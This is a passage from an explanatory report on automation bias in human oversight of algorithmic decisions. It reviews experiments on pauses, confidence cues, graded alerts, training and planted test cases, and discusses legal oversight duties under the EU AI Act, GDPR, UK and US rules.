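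Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change their answer.

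| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses clearly reduced over-reliance, but people who had them still did much worse than unaided people on the meals the AI got wrong. The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

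Overall accuracy was the same with and without the pause, so the pause must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Based on the figures, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals without a pause and 67% with one. If so, a pause improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a more reliable system, a pause would make sense only if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. These are rough estimates, and the five-point loss may be partly due to chance.

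Pauses also annoy people. Participants found these designs more complex, and the more someone liked and trusted an interface, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A manager who chooses software by asking staff what they prefer may therefore pick the version that misleads them most. Pausing for 30 seconds before each of 100 alerts also adds 50 minutes to a shift.

The benefit was uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got the whole answer right (both the ingredient and its best replacement) rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which is not statistically significant. But both groups got better at finding the ingredient itself.

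Over-reliance may be smaller among professionals than among online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while all four that did not find it used experts on tasks like their own. People who are paid a few dollars to judge pictures of food have little reason to check carefully. If professionals do over-rely less, a forced pause would also have less to correct.

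*AI Watchdog* reports a test with 373 participants that was closer to professional decisions. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about which psychiatric patients were at risk of violence. The designs did worst with people who dislike mental effort.

Making a judgement first does not guarantee that people will keep it when it is right. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for injuries and disease on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap, and later the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at X-rays that showed an abnormality.

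Deciding before seeing advice can also make the advice useless. The Colorado caseworkers described earlier reached a view before they opened the risk score, then explained away most scores that disagreed with it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little if they saw them afterwards. Delaying advice therefore makes more sense for an office that worries about wrong advice than for one whose staff miss things that the system catches.

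Jovchevski and colleagues propose gentler forms of friction. A "reflection machine" asks users for the reasons behind their choice, and a "defeater" gives them a reason to doubt the output. They argue for these tools mainly on philosophical grounds. Asking for reasons could plausibly help with strong automation bias, because users would have to justify trusting the system more than the evidence they have seen.

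### Showing how sure the system is

Designers can also show users when to be careful. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors in a simulator. An automated aid identified where ice was forming on the aircraft and recommended a response. Pilots who saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and more often reversed a response that was not working. By contrast, a message that gave the AI's confidence in doubtful cases made no significant difference in Buçinca's meal experiment. The pilots could see the confidence change over time and had an urgent reason to pay attention to it.

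Confidence ratings are only useful if they are lower when the system is wrong. Language models often sound equally sure of right and wrong answers, so some designers get the rating from another source. Qazi and colleagues did this in their 2026 follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. As in the earlier trial, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and for each case they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

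Physicians who had the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a warning about a particular case can help where general training had not been enough. But the interval is wide, and the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure.

The trial's published summary doesn't include results for cases where the light was wrong. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Without a cue, doctors check half of all recommendations and find 50 of the errors. With a cue, they check every recommendation with a red light but only a tenth of those with a green one.

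| Errors that get a red light | Errors doctors find with the cue | Errors doctors find without it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 73 | 50 |
| 40 of 100 | 46 | 50 |

Doctors find more mistakes with less checking when the other models detect 70 out of 100 errors. If the models detect only 40, doctors do worse than with no cue, because the green lights reassure them about the 60 errors the models missed.

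Other models can probably recognise planted errors easily, since they were unlikely to make the same mistakes. But language models learn from much of the same text, so three of them may approve a mistake that a fourth made by itself. If that text contains little about how a disease looks on dark skin, for example, green lights could be wrong more often for patients with dark skin. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with errors that ChatGPT made by itself, and report results for cases where the light was wrong.

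Systems can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with AI input. One group saw every prediction, while the system withheld some from the other. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A message such as "no reliable prediction, examine as usual" might help, but it would need testing.

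### Fewer alerts, in grades

A graded alarm has more than two states. The psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed such displays in 1988 so that people could give more attention to more likely emergencies. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the middle threshold flagged 1,140, and 14% of those flags were right. A hospital could show a red alert above the higher threshold and an amber one between the middle and higher thresholds.

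| Alert | People flagged | Of these, ill | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 512 | 120 | 23% |
| Amber | 628 | 40 | 6% |

Staff could examine the red patients first and find three quarters of the flagged ill people with less than half the work. But they might learn to ignore the amber patients, which would leave 40 ill people unexamined.

Some hospitals have tried grading drug alerts by severity. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two US academic hospitals that used the same list of interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity, and the other showed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most dangerous combinations, they accepted 100% and 34%, but the 100% doesn't measure attention, because the software did not let doctors continue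 with those orders. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

This kind of block removes the doctor's judgement, which is a problem when the alert is wrong. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% under usual practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had received a needed drug late.

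Removing useless alerts is safer than adding stronger ones, if someone has checked which ones are useless. In the outpatient study described earlier, doctors were nearly always right to override allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override kidney alerts. Suppressing the weakest allergy alerts would make kidney alerts stand out only if the hospital kept the kidney alerts at full strength and made them look different.

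The wording of an alert also matters. In the emergency-call experiment by Adam and colleagues, biased advice misled people when it recommended an action but not when it only described a risk.

### Accountability, warnings and practice

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) again tested students in a simulated flight with an imperfect computer. They told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer events that the computer failed to announce and followed fewer wrong prompts. Holding people accountable in this way costs little, but the effect may not carry over to a caseworker who closes 30 files a day for years, because the students expected an interview after a single session.

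Results with airline pilots were less encouraging. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation did check more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In that case, a new rule would not have the same effect on others.

Accountability can also increase over-reliance. The Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier used risk tools partly to protect themselves from criticism. If an office investigates only staff who override a score, its staff will learn to follow the scores. Asking people to explain what they checked, whether or not they followed the score, avoids this incentive but takes more of their time.

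Warnings alone do little, probably because people who believe that a system can fail still have to guess when. They have some effect in laboratory tests, and more if they state how often the system is wrong instead of how often it is right. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught people about automation bias. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning to distrust prompts doesn't help when there is no prompt. Two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people who worked alone, which is a reason to doubt rules that simply require a second signature. In Qazi's earlier trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent planted errors from lowering physicians' scores.

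Seeing an aid fail during training seems to reduce over-reliance more than being told that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone was told that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give a wrong diagnosis during training. The people who saw it fail later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all the readings they should have. The study was small and took place in a laboratory. The effect may fade once people return to a system that is nearly always right, so an organisation would probably have to repeat the training.

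### The effort of disagreeing

In many offices, staff can accept the software's suggestion with one click but must fill in a form to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such extra work in *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions*. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure. Some only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to find and enter the right one.

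People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, perhaps because looking for a replacement showed them that the original was right. Overall accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between participants.

So disagreement doesn't always have to be as easy as possible. The extra step does no harm if a missed error is about as bad as a needless correction, but it does if a missed error means that a sick patient goes home. In that case, a hospital could let doctors reject a score with one click and ask for the reason later.

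In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, and it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Bahner's trainees, by contrast, became more careful after seeing the aid fail, possibly because their training made the failure obvious.

Participants who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. An agency could take this into account when choosing reviewers, but this finding is a correlation, and only 1,230 participants had answered the survey about their attitudes. The kind of error mattered more than attitudes to AI. People caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of figures that were wrong under the reporting rules. A reviewer who notices a wrong date of birth may still miss that a benefits system has applied the wrong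 definition of income, and this second kind of mistake did more damage in Michigan and Australia.

Time pressure can undo all of these measures. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people who worked with systems designed to give quick, direct answers relied on them more over time and then missed even obvious errors. He argues that agencies that measure only speed will not notice this. A manager who installs a system to halve the time per case but also expects reviewers to check each case properly has to decide which takes priority.

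### Planted test cases

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers of a good scoring system face the same problem because its errors are rare. An organisation can plant errors to make them less rare and to measure how many its reviewers catch.

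Airport security has used this method for years under the name Threat Image Projection. The software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, tells the screener afterwards that it was a test, and records the result. This shows that a public body can plant test cases during ordinary work. However, the inserted images test whether screeners find a weapon, not whether they would reject a wrong score.

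It is unclear whether any court, hospital, benefits office or child-welfare agency tests its reviewers by deliberately showing them wrong scores. Spatola asks agencies to test whether staff can detect a model's failures after repeated exposure, but he names none that does. An agency that showed staff wrong scores would need to stop every test case before anyone acted on it and spend staff time on cases that help nobody directly. Reviewers might also resent the tests.

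Planted cases could show how many wrong flags reviewers catch in each group, which most field studies of unequal treatment could not. An agency could write pairs of files that differ only in the person's apparent ethnicity and give both the same wrong score. It would need about 90 test cases per group across the whole office to detect a difference between catching 70% of the errors in one group and 50% in the other. Results for individual reviewers would be much less precise, because a reviewer who caught 70% of 30 planted cases could have a true rate between about 54% and 86%.

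### Whether these measures help every group

A measure that raises average accuracy can still widen the gap between groups, as in the earlier example of reviewers who catch more mistakes in one group than in another. Few studies of over-reliance test for this, and many use tasks that affect no one, such as those involving mazes, meals or emissions tables.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, measured gaps by race and sex. Forty-eight Americans without legal training decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates. They did this with no AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was, in varying order. The researchers made sure that reoffending was equally common in every group. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the average gap in accuracy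 between Black and White candidates was smallest when participants saw the chart.

This result is weaker than it looks, because participants made more decisions in that condition. Someone who decides on only four candidates of each race will often do better with one race by luck, and these chance gaps shrink with more decisions. The last row below gives the expected gap for an unbiased person who has a 60% chance of being right each time.

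| | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation. But chance alone would produce nearly the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that the chart made anyone fairer. It would be easy to repeat with the same number of decisions in each condition.

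Only two of the measures in the table below have separate results for different groups of affected people, and both sets of results come from experiments with invented or summarised cases.

| Measure | Evidence | Setting | Effects on different groups measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Jabbour and colleagues: biased advice cost 9.1 points with them, 11.3 without | 457 clinicians, written cases | Not in the main results |
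| Step-by-step reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues: more right answers, but wrong ones followed as often as with a bare diagnosis | 101 radiologists, published cases | No, only by the doctors' background |
| Forced pause | Buçinca and colleagues: wrong choice followed 48% of the time instead of 64% | 199 online workers, pictures of meals | No, only by the users' liking for mental effort |
| Traffic light from other models | Qazi and colleagues' follow-up: scores 7.6 points higher | 72 physicians, written cases | None in the published summary |
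| Drug alerts sorted by severity | Paterno and colleagues: 29% accepted instead of 10% | Two US hospitals | No |
| Accountability | Skitka and colleagues: fewer errors of both kinds | Students, simulated flight | No |
| Practice with failures | Bahner and colleagues: more checking, but still too little | 24 people, simulated life support | No |
| Less work to correct an error | Beck and colleagues: more errors caught, more needless corrections | 2,784 online workers, emissions tables | No |
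| Planted test cases | In routine use at airports, untested for wrong scores | Luggage screening | No |
| Describing a risk without recommending an action | Adam and colleagues: biased flags did not mislead | 954 clinicians and lay people, summarised emergencies | Yes, by race and religion |
| Chart of the AI's bias | Daish and colleagues: smaller gaps, possibly by chance | 48 lay people, invented parole cases | Yes, by race and sex |

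## Whether a legal duty of human oversight protects people

Few organisations have to use the designs that help people catch a system's mistakes. Lawmakers more often require a person to take part in the decision. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight an extra duty for systems it classes as high-risk. By contrast, data-protection law and the US federal rules mostly restrict automated decisions but exempt those in which a person takes enough part. An agency can therefore gain by appointing a reviewer who does very little.

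### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as decisions on welfare, credit, hiring or asylum. Systems in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, are also high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the Act covers only systems that infer their outputs from their input, so it excludes some automated decision systems. The Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging, which was a fixed calculation written by people.

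Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
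- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The Act sets no minimum for how many wrong outputs overseers should catch.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

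Suppose one checker wrongly confirms 30 of every 100 false matches. If a second checker is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, both will confirm only 9. But the software picks people who look alike, so two checkers who each compare the same photographs will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second trusts the first, both will confirm nearly all 30.

Police may be exempt from this check, because the requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 26 still forbids police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match found in recorded images. In many of the American wrongful arrests, however, a witness had also picked out the suspect, so the match was not formally the only basis for the arrest.

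The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when a decision about them involves the system. Where deployers control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Representative data can still be wrong, for example if a hospital collects oxygen readings from patients of every skin colour with a device that reads too high on dark skin.

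Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to find a slow or hidden fault. Researchers could study the display fault in Allegheny County only because the county kept its records longer.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

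Many existing systems will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. A recruitment tool that a company bought in 2026 and never significantly altered might therefore never come under Article 14.

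The standards matter because they turn "effectively overseen" into something a provider can build and an inspector can check. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on human oversight. It has one clause on awareness of automation bias, another on testing for it, and also covers the independence of people who check biometric matches. The public could comment until 7 October. A testing requirement would go further than the Act's wording, but its value depends on whether the test includes wrong outputs and whether a system can fail it.

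The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), and separate guidelines on the duties are to follow. Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in the law blog Data Protection Report, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a reviewer does not change a system's purpose or the area in which it is used.

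A system on the list can also be exempt from the duty if its provider decides that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them, and that no authority checks the provider's decision in advance. But the exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, which include most risk scores about people.

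### When a score is already the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. European data-protection authorities have long held that a token reviewer does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

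In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a credit agency or the lender using its score makes the decision on a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the method but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

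The court rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges reasoned that counting only the refusal as the decision would leave a gap in people's protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

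How strongly a lender relies on a score is harder to establish, because a lender's decisions can often match the score without the lender deferring to it. A better test is whether the lender still refuses applicants who provide good evidence against a low score. If it almost always does, the score effectively determines the decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the court looked at the whole lending process, not only the reviewer's formal powers. The judgment therefore makes it harder to avoid the GDPR by appointing a nominal reviewer.

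### British and American tests of human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also allows organisations to automate more decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention on request. These rights apply only to solely automated decisions, so someone whose file a clerk glanced at could lose them if the organisation persuades a regulator that this was meaningful involvement.

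An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum safeguards for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security uses this wording to exempt immigration-enforcement tools. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often challenges the administration in court. The memorandum presumes that several of the department's tools are high-impact, but the department's public inventory declares that they are not, because staff do not rely fully on the output. One is a surveillance tower that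 detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department says the AI "merely alerts" them to what it was trained to detect.

Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. This is her best argument, because agents can check each alert but nobody checks the places where the tower raised none. She also argues that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, but that claim is too strong. The Colorado caseworkers, for example, rarely changed their minds because of a score. The dispute over the tower depends mainly on which decision is being considered. The alert may well be the principal basis for sending agents to a place, but an arrest would usually also depend on what they find there.

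California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test for businesses. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. An Illinois law, in force since January 2026, instead forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers when they use AI.

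| Rule | What matters about the human's part | What happens if the human's part is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Irrelevant to whether a listed use is high-risk | Oversight is still required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision is solely automated, including a score that others draw strongly on | The restriction does not apply |
| UK law | Whether human involvement is meaningful | The special safeguards do not apply |
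| US federal memorandum | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision | The minimum safeguards do not apply |
| California's rules | Whether the person can interpret, review and change the result | The duties for automated decisions do not apply |

In the last four rows, the organisation usually makes the first judgement about its own reviewers, and it benefits if it finds them adequate.

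### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, whose experiments on risk scores appear earlier, surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight that any of these approaches require. Reviewers defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do both unevenly across groups. Explanations and training had not reliably solved these problems.

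Green also objects that the duty makes flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a model by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green adds that the promise of oversight may help a tool win approval. The British government has defended its Universal Credit model partly by citing human oversight, and Homeland Security's exemptions rest on similar reasoning.

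The objection about legitimacy has held up better than the claim about ability. Allegheny's screeners and the doctors in the intensive-care simulation avoided following many wrong outputs, so people can apparently oversee these systems when they have their own evidence and time to form a view. A law that only requires a reviewer doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will have that evidence or time.

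### A duty that is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier find a similar weakness in the AI Act. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. It makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias arises when the deployer uses the system, and the deployer controls workload, staffing and much of the training. A software company can put a warning on the screen but can't stop a benefits office from giving each clerk 80 files a day. They argue that the deployer's duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers should be read as including measures against automation bias. This is plausible, but a court might disagree because Article 26 does not mention the bias.

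They also fear that providers will try to meet the duty with just a notice in the manual. The experiments on training showed that warnings alone do little. A cautious provider might instead encourage reviewers to doubt everything. The deployer would then pay for needless corrections, and some people would have correct decisions about them overturned.

A breach would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not show why the reviewer made it. The right decision is also not always clear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. But inviting one more woman would close the gap, so a reviewer could reasonably consider the result fair. Laux and Ruschemeier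 expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions or look for decisions made too quickly.

This difficulty is smaller for a whole office than for a single case. Suppose an inspector planted 30 wrong outputs and reviewers caught 15. The true catch rate would probably be between about 33% and 67%, which is enough to show that the office falls short of a standard of, say, 80%. The law lacks both such a standard and a duty to run the test. Laux and Ruschemeier think testing each oversight arrangement may be the gold standard, but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. The testing clause in the 2026 draft standard is a step towards such testing.

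### What defenders of human review can say

Defenders can reply that reviewers do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify other purposes, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity and making someone answerable. They criticise laws that require a human without specifying which of these jobs the person should do. A clerk who can explain a refusal may be unable to detect statistical bias, and vice versa.

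Review also lets people use facts the system lacks, as the few judges who outperformed the bail algorithm seem to have done. Defendants and claimants need someone with the authority to hear them, even if most reviewers do so imperfectly.

Some defenders of human oversight value human judgement even where it is less accurate than a program's. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement. A program can't meet this condition because, unlike a judge, it could never be a defendant. This is a reason to keep people in charge of criminal sentencing, but it carries less weight for a sepsis alert, where patients mainly want the right treatment.

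Courts can also test whether human review is real. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement had been much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. The drivers had to sue to get this result, and most people affected by a score will never sue.

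### Alternatives to relying on the reviewer

Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. Amsterdam's welfare experiment came close to this. However, a general requirement would be expensive, and a short pilot can miss rare errors or differences between small groups.

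Audits of outcomes by group can find patterns that no individual reviewer would see. They need data on ethnicity and other sensitive characteristics, and European law restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus widens permission to process it to find and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An audit also has to measure the right outcome, as the health score trained on cost showed.

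Agencies could log every override with the reviewer's first judgement and reasons. This would show whether staff override high scores more readily for one group than for another. Logging costs little once the software supports it, but staff who know that managers read the log may override less.

Notice and appeal give the affected person a chance to object, but most people do not appeal. If an agency wrongly flags 980 people and 5% of them appeal, appeals will correct at most 49 cases. They protect everyone else only if the agency looks for the same mistake in other files. Australia's welfare agency did not do this during Robodebt.

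Banning a system removes the need to oversee it, but also any benefit it offers. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, so whether a system is allowed still depends partly on human involvement.

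These measures would have had different effects in three cases described earlier. The answers below are judgements about what each could plausibly have revealed or stopped.

| Measure | Robodebt's averaging | Health score trained on cost | Display fault in Allegheny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof beforehand that review works | Yes, since the online phase had no official to check debts | Probably, if the test measured illness | Only if the test used live data |
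| Outcome audit by group | Perhaps not, since uneven income mattered more than group | Yes, if it measured illness | Unlikely |
| Logged overrides with reasons | No, as there was no reviewer | Unlikely, as each doctor saw few cases | Probably, since records contradicted scores |
| Notice and appeal | Partly, for those who appealed | No, as patients left out would rarely know | Unlikely |
| Ban | Yes, if officials obeyed it | Yes, but some patients would lose help | Yes, but the county would lose the tool |

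Requiring proof beforehand rates well in the table partly because the rating assumes a demanding test. If an agency could choose an easy test, the requirement would add little to a signed statement that a human is in charge.

### Evidence that such duties change outcomes

It is too early to tell whether the AI Act's oversight duties work, because they do not apply until December 2027. The GDPR has applied for longer, but we cannot tell from individual judgments, such as the one in SCHUFA, how many wrong decisions its Article 22 has prevented. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the data-protection authority acted against the use of nationality rather than a lack of human review.

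Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by concluding that its staff have enough influence over the decision. The federal memorandum has the same weakness.

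The best field evidence on rules for reviewers comes from Allegheny County, where a default of investigating high-scoring reports was associated with a smaller racial gap. That rule limited reviewers' discretion, whereas most oversight laws are meant to protect it. The studies in Allegheny, Kentucky and Virginia did not test a general legal duty of human oversight, so they cannot show what effect Article 14 will have.

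The AI Act's staggered dates could provide a better test. From December 2027, new welfare and credit systems will have to meet the oversight rules, while many older ones will not. Researchers could insert the same wrong outputs into both and compare how many of these errors reviewers catch for each group of applicants. Newer systems will also differ from older ones in other ways, so the comparison would be much stronger if authorities also measured both before the rules apply.
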